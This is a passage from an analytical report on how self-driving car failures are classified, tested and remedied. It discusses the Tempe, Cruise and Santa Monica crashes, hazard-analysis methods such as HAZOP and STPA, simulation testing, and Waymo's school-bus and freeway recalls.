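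The car pulled over because its policy was responding to that mistaken picture of the collision. In a replay with ideal capability, the system correctly detects that it has hit a person and that she is under the car. Exponent found that the errors led the car to continue instead of making an emergency stop, so in that case the existing policy would probably have kept it still. This supports classifying the dragging as a capability failure.

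The acceptable-policy replay supports the opposite conclusion. Suppose perception makes the same three errors, but the policy forbids the car to move after it may have hit a person until somebody has established where that person is. The car then stays put and does not drag her. The system had enough information to apply this rule despite its errors. It had tracked a pedestrian, registered another car hitting her, detected a collision of its own, and then lost track of her, which was a good reason not to drive.

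The dragging was therefore a mixed failure in which either correction would have been enough, as in Tempe, and its kind is "wrong action after a collision". The policy can be defended as sensible for the type of collision the system identified. There is a strong case for pulling over after minor contact between vehicles, because a car with a scraped side that stays in a live lane invites a second crash, and no policy can be right for every possible perception error. That case is weaker when the system has just detected someone being hit in front of it, and weaker still because waiting a few minutes only delays traffic, while moving can kill someone. Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have performed better than the robotaxi.

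### Santa Monica, 2026

At about 8.30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings.

The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left into 24th Street with nobody aboard. Five vehicles were queueing at the stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and ran into the road between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell and then walked to the kerb.

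The speed limit at the crash site was 25 mph, but a 15 mph stretch ended only about 40 feet before it, so the car must have left that stretch roughly two seconds before the crash. The NTSB has not published the car's speed in the 15 mph stretch. The car may have been going slower there, as it had just turned out of a junction.

According to Waymo, the system detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) also quotes the company's model-based estimate that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo has the most to gain from these figures. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph starting speed and the braking, but has not published an impact speed.

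If Waymo's figures are right, the car reacted very well, and nothing suggests a component fault or a capability failure. Assuming equally hard braking at 7 m/s², hitting her at 6 mph rather than 14 mph means starting to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner. However, Waymo compares the car with a human "in this same situation", so the comparison measures the reaction but assumes the same approach speed.

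A short calculation shows how much the approach speed mattered. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance that slowed the car from 17 mph to 6 mph would have brought a slower car to a complete stop from

√(17² − 6²) ≈ 16 mph

if the girl had stepped out at the same distance ahead. The next table applies the same reasoning to both drivers. It assumes that both brake at 7 m/s², that the Waymo takes 0.3 seconds to respond, and that the human takes 0.6.

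| Approach speed | Waymo's reaction | Attentive human's reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at just under 6 mph | Hits her at about 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops | Hits her at about 10 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops | Stops |

The Waymo would probably have stopped without touching her if it had been travelling at the limit that applied 40 feet earlier. A person with slower reactions who chose to pass the queue at 12 mph would also have done better than the Waymo at 17 mph. The reported speeds are rounded, so the boundary between stopping in time and hitting her could be a mile an hour or so either side of 16 mph. Still, the margin was small enough that a modest change in the driving policy could have prevented the collision, however good the braking was.

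Whether the policy should have been different depends on the standard applied. When it opened its investigation, NHTSA (2026) noted that the crash happened at the normal drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reported that the agency is examining whether the car exercised appropriate caution in these circumstances. The agency is also examining the car's "intended behavior in school zones and neighboring areas", including its adherence to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact.

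The provisional verdict is a behavioural failure of the "too little margin" kind. A queue of cars outside a school at the start of the day gives more warning than a single parked van, because the cars are there to let children out. A competent and careful driver would pass the queue slowly enough to stop for a child who ran out, and the car would have lost almost nothing by doing the same. This verdict depends on the system having registered the queue and having map or sensor data that placed it beside a school. It very likely had registered the queue, since it detected the girl so promptly, and it is plausible that it had the location data, since the car had just stopped at the school's door.

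The case that there was no failure is stronger here than in the other two crashes. The car was 8 mph below the limit, it reacted faster than a person would have, and the child walked away. Its speed of 17 mph might even show that the policy was already allowing for the school. Setting the acceptable maximum at 16 mph after learning that 17 was too fast would be fitting the standard to the outcome, and even 12 mph would have been too fast if the child had been moving faster or had appeared later.

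An investigator could meet that objection by asking drivers or examiners what speed is suitable beside a school queue, without telling them about the crash, and then using the answer as the standard for every Waymo that has passed such a queue. If most of them say 20 mph, the verdict changes, because the collision would be unavoidable under that standard.

An answer to NHTSA's question about intended behaviour could also show whether Waymo had specified a lower speed near schools at drop-off time, which this car exceeded, or only the posted limit. In the information request that Waymo replied to, NHTSA also asked how often each vehicle had crossed a school zone or made a pickup or drop-off in one.

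After the collision, the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote assistant called the emergency services, and directed the car to the kerb only after the girl had walked out of the road. This response is close to the policy that would have prevented the dragging in San Francisco.

The NTSB had not announced a probable cause by September 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November on a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query concerns how the cars behave around school buses and does not establish anything about this crash.

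### Acting on a doubtful picture

The capability and behavioural parts of the Tempe and San Francisco failures were connected. Both systems misperceived the scene, and both had signs that their perception was unreliable. Uber's software repeatedly changed its classification of the same object, and Cruise's lost track of a pedestrian it had just been following. Neither driving policy became more cautious as a result.

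Fixing perception would have prevented both outcomes in a replay, and a developer might reasonably stop there, but the policy would still respond just as badly to the next perception error. Uber changed both perception and policy after Tempe. Its software now keeps an object's movement history when the classification changes, allows for people crossing outside crosswalks, and brakes hard even if that will only reduce the force of an impact.

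### Causes in the company

The Tempe findings also cover how Uber ran its test programme. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations was expected to do that job as well. In the autumn of 2017, Uber cut the number of employees in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video. Uber also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

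The last decision, to disable Volvo's braking system, may have mattered a great deal. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed ideal sensors, so the real results could have been worse. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and kept Volvo's braking active, which shows that the technical obstacle could be overcome.

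The missing provision for jaywalkers shows most clearly how Uber's organisation affected the car's driving. Uber's operator trainers knew that pedestrians cross in the middle of the block and built closed-course exercises around it, yet the software did not include this as a possible goal for pedestrians. The NTSB faults Uber for failing to manage this foreseeable risk. An engineer could correct the prediction code, but the company also needed a way to pass on what its trainers and operators knew to the people who wrote the requirements.

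The safety researcher Carl Macrae reanalysed the public reports on Tempe in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022). He sorts the sources of risk into five domains: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (what people knew or could know) and cultural. His framework helps analysts look beyond the operator's phone or a line of code. It does not separate behavioural failures from capability failures, and an investigation needs both analyses. A planning team cannot work out what to change from the NTSB's phrase "inadequate safety culture". The team needs to know that the planner limited its braking, and investigators must still explain why nobody challenged that limit.

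An organisational cause should therefore have its own entry in the record, alongside the vehicle's failure. The investigator should also ask whether a different decision by the company would have changed the driving or its result. Keeping Volvo's braking active very probably would have. A second employee might have noticed the pedestrian, or at least discouraged the first from watching television. Appointing a safety manager is harder to connect to the Tempe crash, although it might have led to both of the other changes.

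By the same test, some of Cruise's conduct does not count as a cause. Its leaders and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging the morning after the crash, according to Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later. One reason it gave was that Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash, which Cruise acknowledged. The chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and later laid off 24 per cent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

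All of this happened after the car had stopped, so none of it can have caused the dragging. It may point to habits that also affected how Cruise designed and tested its post-collision policy, but Quinn Emanuel expressly excluded the company's safety processes from its report. To establish an organisational cause, an investigator would need to know who approved the rule for pulling over, which collisions Cruise had tested it on, and whether anyone had asked what the car should do if a person was underneath it.

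## Testing for behavioural failures and counting them on the road

Developers can ask, before any car drags someone, what a car should do when a person is underneath it. The hard part is thinking of the question. Engineers who go through a list of components and ask how each could break will not find it, because a car can drag someone while every component is working.

### Starting from the driving instead of the parts

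The alternative is to start from what the vehicle does on the road. In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins has the analyst describe the intended driving and the situations it has to cope with, list the ways the driving could deviate, and work out which deviations are dangerous in which situations. Hawkins points out that deviations can come not only from malfunctions but also from errors in the specification, poor interaction between the vehicle and its surroundings, or driving outside the ODD.

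For the second step, many analysts use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that engineers developed for chemical plants. The engineers combined each flow of material with guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less". For a car, the analyst combines similar words with a manoeuvre. Hawkins says there is little guidance on choosing guidewords for automated driving, so the ones below are only one possible set. In this example, the car is passing a parked van and should slow from 30 to 20 mph before it reaches the pavement that the van hides.

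| Deviation | What the car does | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Keeps to 30 mph | Somebody steps out |
| Too late | Starts to slow only just before the van | Somebody steps out |
| Too close | Passes 30 cm from the van | The van's driver opens the door |
| Too much | Brakes hard, or stops behind a van it could pass | Another vehicle is following closely |
| In conflict with another goal | Crosses the centre line to leave more room | A vehicle is coming the other way |

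An engineer can turn each row into a measurement. Slowing from 30 to 20 mph at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 25 metres, so a car that starts slowing ten metres before the hidden pavement will reach it at about 26 mph. A tester can check the car's speed there without anyone stepping into the road.

HAZOP can miss this kind of failure because it looks for deviations from the intended driving. If the developer intended the car to pass at 30 mph, doing so is not a deviation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore first check that the intended behaviour is itself safe, which is the important check for the van, and only then look at deviations from it.

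A second method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the commands that one part of the system gives another. The analyst asks when it would be unsafe for a command to be missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon. The method suits behavioural failures because it does not assume that anything has broken, but it can produce an unmanageable list of causes. Hawkins cites an analysis of a lane-centring system that found more than 1,000 causal factors. Grouping the results by what the vehicle does makes them easier to use. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) describes a study that applied both methods to a generic robotaxi and identified 42 vehicle-level hazards. *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) combines STPA with a list of driving competencies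 for cars that share the driving with a person.

### How many missed detections it takes to cause a crash

Dangerous driving can also start with perception errors, and developers need to know how many errors the car can tolerate. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model (STEAM) adds time to ISO 21448's account of cause and effect. It describes a hazardous behaviour by how far and for how long the car departs from the intended driving. It then uses the same two measures to describe the sequence of errors in a component that would produce that behaviour.

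In their worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s (about 34 mph) has a stationary vehicle 117.5 metres ahead. Its policy is to brake at 1 m/s² and stop five metres short, which takes 15 seconds. It can brake at up to 8 m/s² if it has to. Czarnecki and Kuwajima then interrupt the braking. During an interruption the car drives as it would on an empty road, so it speeds up again at 1 m/s² until it is back at 15 m/s. They calculate the worst impact that a given total interruption could cause:

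| Total time without braking | Worst possible impact speed |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision |
| 2.29 s | 12 mph |
| 2.76 s | 17 mph |
| 3.57 s | 23 mph |

The timing of an interruption matters as much as its length. In one run, two interruptions totalling four seconds led to an impact at 6 m/s (13 mph), and a single badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds would have done the same.

They then work backwards through the software. The planner stops braking whenever the tracker, which follows objects from one frame to the next, loses the vehicle ahead. The tracker keeps an object for a few frames after the detector last reported it, so it can make up for some of the detector's misses and never adds any. At ten frames a second, the detector can therefore miss the vehicle in up to 18 of the approach's 150 frames without causing a collision. This gives the perception team a testable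 target for this scene only, and the calculation assumes perfect measurement of distance and speed and no reaction delay.

The figure of 19 also depends on the driving policy. In the worst case, the car stops detecting the vehicle near the end of the approach, when it has slowed to about 2.5 m/s, and then accelerates towards it. If the policy instead held the car's speed for a few seconds after losing something it had been braking for, the same equations would put the limit at about 2.96 seconds, or 29 frames. If a car with the original policy crashed after 25 badly timed misses, the detector would have failed, but holding its speed would have prevented the collision. An investigator could reasonably call that a mixed failure.

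### A driving test for software

Calculations like these cover only the situations an analyst has thought of, so the finished software still needs testing. Liu and colleagues built two tests and tried them on Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They gave the software the true positions of surrounding objects instead of sensor data, so its failures could come from errors in prediction, planning or control, but not perception.

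The Driver Licensing Test has 14 scenarios, such as a cut-in or a pedestrian crossing, which represent 71.5 per cent of crashes in this kind of urban driving. Each scenario contains between 33 and 84 cases at low, medium and high risk. The software drives every case three times, fails the case if it collides even once, and fails the scenario if it fails any case. Autoware passed six of the 14. Some of the results form a pattern:

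| Scenario | Cases | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 | 0 |
| Pedestrian crosses elsewhere | 33 | 26 |
| The car joins a roundabout | 40 | 0 |
| Another vehicle joins while the car is on the roundabout | 74 | 55 |
| The car turns left | 53 | 0 |
| Another vehicle turns left as the car goes straight on | 57 | 21 |

Autoware did well where it had to give way but badly where it could expect others to do so. Turning right was an exception, with 11 failures in 37 cases. The pattern looks like a policy of relying on other people to obey the rules, but Liu and colleagues think the software failed to recognise that pedestrians away from crosswalks meant to cross. That would be a prediction error, and so a capability failure. In one low-risk case, the pedestrian was 14.7 metres away at the start, but the car braked only when it was very close, and never harder than 2.5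 m/s². A prediction error could explain why the car braked late, but the weak braking points to the planner or the controller.

The test is worse at catching a bad choice of speed. The testers cannot set the car's speed, so they fit the cases to the speed it chooses. They leave out any case that would need harder braking than human drivers have shown. Suppose a pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead. A car at 20 mph needs to brake at 3.3 m/s² to stop in time, and a car at 30 mph needs 7.5 m/s². If the braking limit were 7 m/s², the slower car would have to pass this case, but the testers would leave it out for the faster car.

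To test the choice of speed, engineers could send the car down the same street several times, with a van at the kerb, with nothing there, and with an obstacle too low to hide anyone. Nobody would step out in any of the runs, and the engineers would measure how fast the car passes. A car that drives at the same speed every time makes no allowance for the pavement hidden by the van. This test is inferred from the van collision and is not part of Liu and colleagues' programme.

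They also ran ten cases on a test track with a Tesla using Full Self-Driving, and the car passed them all. The researchers meant this only to show that the method works with a real car. If the ten cases were a random sample, a car that fails 26 per cent of such cases would still pass all ten about one time in 20.

### Driving in simulated traffic

The Driving Intelligence Test lets dangerous situations develop by themselves. The software drives laps of a simulated town among vehicles that behave like human drivers and occasionally make human mistakes. Real crashes are so rare that an honest simulation would take far too long, so Liu and colleagues make the dangerous manoeuvres more common and then correct for having done so:

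crash probability ≈ average over all laps of (1 if the lap ends in a crash, otherwise 0) × (natural probability of the lap ÷ its probability in the test)

If a certain cut-in happens once in a million laps on real roads but once in a thousand laps in the test, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. After about 3,500 laps, the estimate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the rate for human drivers in Michigan, which is 3 per million miles.

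This result comes from one open-source system in simulation and is not evidence about commercial robotaxis. The simulated human drivers crash at almost exactly the Michigan rate, but the researchers tuned the drivers' error rates to the Michigan crash data, so the match is weaker evidence of realism than it seems. The count also leaves out laps on which the car got stuck, so it misses obstruction.

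Three problems from the laps show why test results still need classifying. On a small roundabout, the car changed its path to avoid another vehicle, hit a software error and stopped for good. The developers fixed the error, which was probably a component fault. At another roundabout, the car had priority and did not slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was in its path. It had located the other vehicle and could have slowed earlier, so this is the clearest behavioural failure of the three. In the third case, the car stopped on a green light and blocked the junction because its prediction software, which took no account of traffic lights, predicted that a vehicle facing a red light would drive through. The stop looks like excessive caution but is a capability failure, so making the policy bolder would be the wrong repair.

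### Switching from waiting to going

A car at a yield sign can wait for an approaching vehicle to pass or go before it arrives. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* examined how eight driving systems choose between the two, which the paper calls a cautious and a progress policy. Going is safe only if both of these hold:

- time for the car to reach the conflict point ≤ distance of the approaching vehicle ÷ its speed;
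- distance the car needs to brake from the speed it has then reached ≤ distance from the conflict point to the stationary vehicle beyond it.

Suppose the car starts from rest ten metres before the conflict point and accelerates at 2 m/s². It gets there in 3.2 seconds. A vehicle doing 30 mph covers 42 metres in that time, so the car should wait if the vehicle is nearer than that. (A real car would add a margin for the length of the vehicles.) If the car's planner wrongly uses an acceleration of 3 m/s², it will set the limit at 35 metres, and the car will pull out in front of a vehicle between 35 and 42 metres away.

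In simulation, the researchers placed vehicles at distances on both sides of this limit. The most common failures came at the switch from waiting to going, where the car went without enough time. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight systems failed this way in 47.5 to 71.5 per cent of the test cases, and the eighth failed more generally. At merges, the share ranged from 0.8 to 31.5 per cent. The researchers chose the test cases for their difficulty, so these shares do not show how often the systems would fail on the road.

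The paper suggests that the systems probably overestimate how quickly the car can reach the conflict point, which would be a capability failure. The same cases would produce a behavioural failure in a policy that judged the time correctly but counted on the other driver to slow a little, because the approaching vehicle in these tests never slows. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to compare the arrival time the planner expected with the actual one.

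Apollo had the fewest such failures at merges (0.8 per cent), but it was also the only system that waited without good reason, which it did in 12.7 per cent of cases. A tester who counted only collisions would have missed this. Another system, LMDrive, merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away, but waited when the researchers added a second vehicle behind the first, at 45 metres. The extra vehicle should have made no difference. Software this inconsistent may pass a hard case and still fail an easier one, so testers have to try the easy cases as well.

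Test designers can also blame the wrong vehicle. The paper cites a manual review of 192 accidents from one automated testing tool. The other simulated vehicles had caused 151 of them.

### A model in which policy failures dominate

None of these tests shows how much of the total risk comes from the policy. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) approach that question in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, using the mathematical model of intersections mentioned earlier. The modelled car is in one of eight states, depending on whether it is at a junction or between junctions, whether its speed is above or below 15 m/s, and whether it is braking for a hazard. The rates at which it moves between states come from recordings of human drivers, but the researchers had to assume how often the policy fails, and they chose the perception failure rates in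 these experiments.

In one experiment, perception misses one hazard in 1,000 and the policy always responds correctly to hazards detected in time. The probability of a serious accident within 9,100 hours of driving is about 0.1 per cent. In another, perception is perfect but the policy fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ after a correct detection, and the probability is 1.2 per cent. Popov and colleagues conclude that safety is very sensitive to the policy. However, the two failure figures are not directly comparable, because the one for perception is a probability per hazard and the one for the policy is a rate over time.

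They then let both parts fail. The results fell into two groups, one with a policy failure rate of 10⁻⁶ and the other with 10⁻⁵, and the other settings made almost no difference within each group. This is because an accident that starts with perception needs two failures in the same event, an overlooked hazard and then a failure to recover, whereas an accident that starts with the policy needs only one. But the group with the worse policy also had worse perception, so the gap cannot be attributed to the policy alone.

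This conclusion depends on perception failures being rare. Popov and colleagues call their assumed rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 "likely very optimistic". In the perception-only experiments, the risk rose roughly in proportion to the number of overlooked hazards. If that pattern held at higher rates, a car that overlooked one hazard in 100 would have about a 1 per cent chance of a serious accident, nearly as high as in the policy experiment.

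The model could also understate the policy's importance, because its hazards arise outside the car and its speeds come from human drivers. It leaves out cases where the car itself creates the danger, such as by driving too fast past a van. Its most useful lesson for a developer is that if perception improves, a growing share of the remaining failures will be failures of policy.

### What disengagement reports record

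With road data, researchers don't have to assume failure rates, but the data have other problems. For years the best-known public source was California's disengagement reports, in which companies testing automated vehicles state how often the system stopped driving or a test driver took over. Khan and colleagues analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023, which cover software that is now several years old. On average, human drivers initiated 86 per cent of the disengagements, sometimes only as a precaution.

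Only 4 per cent of the reports contained distinct descriptions of what had happened. Khan and colleagues sorted the known causes into prediction (24 per cent), planning (21), the system's hardware and software (17), perception (17), control (11), localisation, meaning the car's knowledge of its own position (9), and causes outside the driving system (1). California gave the companies no categories, so each described its disengagements in its own way, and Khan and colleagues say their labels generally describe what went wrong and not the root cause. The 21 per cent for planning should therefore not be read as the share of behavioural failures.

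Earlier reports had the same weakness. Between September 2014 and November 2018, companies reported about 160,000 disengagements over 3.7 million miles. Researchers who studied them discarded about 147,000 from two companies, partly because those companies described every human takeover with the same words, "operator takeover".

Even a perfect disengagement report would record only the driving that a test driver disliked. A driver who habitually passes parked vans at 30 mph will not take over when the car does the same, and a cautious driver may take over when the car was about to slow down by itself. The number of disengagements therefore depends on the drivers and their instructions as well as on the car. A robotaxi with nobody at the wheel has no driver to take over.

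### Few crashes and one repeated failure

Researchers mostly compare crash rates when they study driverless fleets. Results such as the 68 per cent reduction that Teoh and colleagues found for Waymo are the right evidence for whether the service as a whole causes less harm, but poor evidence about any particular driving habit.

Suppose a fleet drives ten million miles. At the Michigan rate, human drivers would have 30 crashes over that distance, and a fleet with a rate 68 per cent lower would have about ten. Suppose the cars pass a parked van too fast once every 100 miles, and somebody steps out in one of every 100,000 such passes. The fleet would then make 100,000 fast passes and have one collision from them on average. Fixing the fault would cut the expected number of crashes from ten to nine, which is far too small a change to detect. There is also a 37 per cent chance that the fleet would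 have no such collision.

Tesla's rolling stop is a real example of this. It was in service for 15 months, yet Tesla knew of no crashes it had caused. Judging the software by its crashes would have revealed no problem with how it handled stop signs.

Other indicators come closer to the behaviour, but each has its own gap:

| Indicator | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate | Total harm compared with human drivers | Bad driving that has not yet met a person in the wrong place |
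| Citations | Violations that a police officer saw | Nearly everything else, including unsafe driving within the law |
| Rule violations in the logs | Repeated breaches of rules that software can check | Thin margins, and signs or signals the car never detected |
| Near misses | Thin margins around other road users | Fast passes beside an empty pavement |
| Disengagements | Driving that a test driver disliked | Driving that the test driver accepted |
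| Failures per opportunity | How often the car repeats a known behaviour | Behaviours that nobody has thought to look for |

Citations are the weakest of these for measuring a rate, because the number of stops depends on where officers happen to be. The Waymo stopped in San Bruno, for example, made its illegal U-turn in front of police. Software can check every trip for violations, but it handles some rules better than others. According to *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, most test methods either ignore traffic rules or check only simple ones, such as stopping at a red light. To check who had priority at a junction, software must interpret the map and the movements of everyone there.

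Near misses are more common than crashes, so they give results sooner. An analyst can define one by the braking it would take to avoid a collision:

required deceleration = (closing speed)² ÷ (2 × distance)

The threshold for a near miss is a choice, and a company that sets it after seeing the data can make its record look better or worse. A near miss also requires a second road user, so driving fast past an empty pavement does not count as one.

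The paper objects to incident rates per mile for a related reason. A car can cover a long distance on quiet roads without having to do anything difficult, so the number of conflicts it met and how they ended matter more than the distance. The same reasoning applies to driving that has not yet led to a conflict. For the van, the useful figure is the number of fast passes divided by the number of times a car passed a parked vehicle that hid the pavement, and for the rolling stop, it is the number of incomplete stops divided by the number of stop signs the car came to.

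Behavioural failure rates can be estimated from far less data than collision rates. If a fleet passes parked vans too fast 2 per cent of the time, a random sample of 500 passes should contain about ten examples, whereas it would take five million passes to expect one collision.

Analysts should also group the examples before counting them. The paper describes a set of 330 simulated scenarios, of which 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated those four with changes that should not have affected the driving. A developer who counts 52 problems will overestimate the work needed. On the road the opposite mistake is more likely, because a company may treat 52 complaints from different streets as isolated events when the same line of policy caused them all.

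## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A developer who has traced 52 complaints to one line of policy still has to decide what to change. Knowing the cause narrows the choice, because each kind of cause points to a different part of the system, usually one that a different team of engineers works on.

| Cause | Main remedy | Likely wasted effort |
|---|---|---|
| Component fault | Repair the part, or correct the code to match its specification | Rewriting a specification that was sound |
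| Capability failure | Better sensors, or better recognition, prediction or control software | Adding a rule about a hazard the car doesn't detect |
| Behavioural failure | A changed rule, cost function, training set or speed policy | Giving the same policy a clearer view |
| Mixed failure | Usually a repair to each part | Stopping after the first repair that prevents the crash in a replay |

For a behavioural failure, the remedy also depends on how the policy came to drive badly. Tesla could end its cars' rolling stops by switching off a function its developers had deliberately written. If a rule is missing, somebody has to write it. If the policy copied careless drivers, engineers have to change the recordings it learns from or how much weight each one gets. Increasing the penalty for a collision has little effect on a planner that estimates the chance of a collision as near zero. A new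 written requirement has no effect on a trained network until engineers retrain the network or add a check on its output.

### Driving within a weakness

A change of policy can make up for a capability limit if the car can tell when the limit applies and has a safe way to drive within it. In the simplest case, limited sensor range, the car has to be able to stop within the distance at which it detects people. If in heavy rain it reliably detects pedestrians only within 40 metres, responds in half a second and can brake at 5 m/s², it can drive at up to about 39 mph. Driving at that speed might also be a hazard on a road where everybody else is doing 60 mph, so the car should probably stay off that road until the rain eases.

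The same reasoning applies to recognition. A car that can't detect whether a school bus has its lights flashing can treat every stopped school bus as if children were boarding, though it will sometimes wait needlessly. But if the software classifies the bus as a lorry, the rule won't apply, and only better recognition will help.

### Limits on where and when the fleet drives

Keeping cars away from a situation works whatever the cause, so a company can do it before anyone has classified the failure. Waymo did this with floods in 2026. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars might slow but not stop on faster roads after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross. Because the cars detected the water, this suggests a behavioural failure, but if they misjudged the depth, it was also partly a capability failure. As an interim remedy, Waymo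 tightened its weather limits and updated its maps. All the affected cars had these changes by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development (NHTSA, 2026).

Motorway construction zones were harder to classify. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed in July, Waymo said that its cars might drive into such zones at speed because they wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards (a behavioural failure), failed to recognise the zone (a capability failure), or both. In November California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of these incidents, and the company then stopped using freeways across the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, over closed freeway lanes, before the remedy was finished.

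A limit doesn't change the driving policy, so the cars will drive the same way once the company lifts the limit. It may also lead passengers to switch to human drivers who are no safer. Limits make the most sense when the harm could be severe, the cause is uncertain and the company can define the limit narrowly.

### The school-bus recall

Waymo's trouble with school buses shows that a plausible remedy can leave part of a problem unfixed. Blad reports that every American state requires drivers to stop for a bus that is loading or unloading children on a two-lane road without a median. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped bus. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children getting off, and down its left side past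 the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Many more violations occurred in Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. The district had documented 19 by 20 November.

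Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had features to keep them out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

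On this account, the defect was a mixed failure, and correcting either the prediction or the policy would have been enough. The old prediction method had not triggered the behaviour, so better prediction would have kept the cars stopped. A policy that put obeying the stop arm ahead of keeping clear of the bus would also have kept them stopped. Changing the policy was the better repair, because a car may sometimes really be in a bus's way and must still wait. Waymo made that change, along with others to how its cars behave around school buses.

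Waymo's engineers had identified the problem in October while looking into a rise in such events. The company began installing the update on 5 November and finished on 17 November. It decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the recall on 10 December. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the defect and said that no collisions had occurred.

This defect is a less certain explanation for what happened in Atlanta. According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, that the car could not see the flashing lights or stop sign, and that it kept a safe distance from the children. If the signals were out of view at first, the car may have lacked the information it needed to wait. But it passed an extended crossing arm at the front of the bus, which was a strong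 clue, and then the stop arm. The kind of failure is "breaking a traffic rule", but the cause can't be determined without the car's logs.

Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. The recalled defect can't have caused any that came before the August release.

### Violations after the update

On 20 November the Austin district complained of five violations since Waymo announced the update in a letter of 5 November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* quotes the district as concluding that the updates were "clearly not working". The five violations were weak evidence of that, because installation continued until 17 November and some of the cars may not have had the new software.

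Later violations are harder to dismiss. On 19 December a Waymo drove through an opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a bus with its stop arm out. By mid-January the district's total had reached 24. The first 19 violations occurred over about 13 weeks of term, and the next five over about five weeks of term. If the rate had not changed, about seven would be expected in those five weeks, and there would be five or fewer about a quarter of the time by chance. The Austin figures therefore give little sign that the update worked, though they do not show that it failed completely.

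The best-documented case happened just before 8 a.m. on 12 January 2026. According to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided five-lane road, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo moved, but there were no crashes.

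The car moved after a person gave it a wrong answer. Nothing in those findings suggests that it moved because its software had classified it as blocking the bus. On video, the driving looks much like the behaviour covered by Waymo's earlier recall, but changing the rule about priority vehicles would not prevent it.

The published facts don't show whether the car also had a behavioural failure. If its sensors clearly registered the lights and stop arms, the fault was in a policy that let one agent's answer override them. If the car couldn't make out the signals, it had a capability limit. Stopping to ask was a sensible way to drive within that limit, but the safeguard failed. In either case, the car could have kept waiting until it had its own evidence that the signals were off. Waiting permanently beside a parked bus would be obstruction, so a rule like this would need a way to end the wait,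 such as a second agent's opinion. Waymo could also change what its agents see or how it trains them, but the NTSB has not published why this agent answered "No".

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported another violation in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall's remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after the update was complete, and it will look for the causes of these later incidents.

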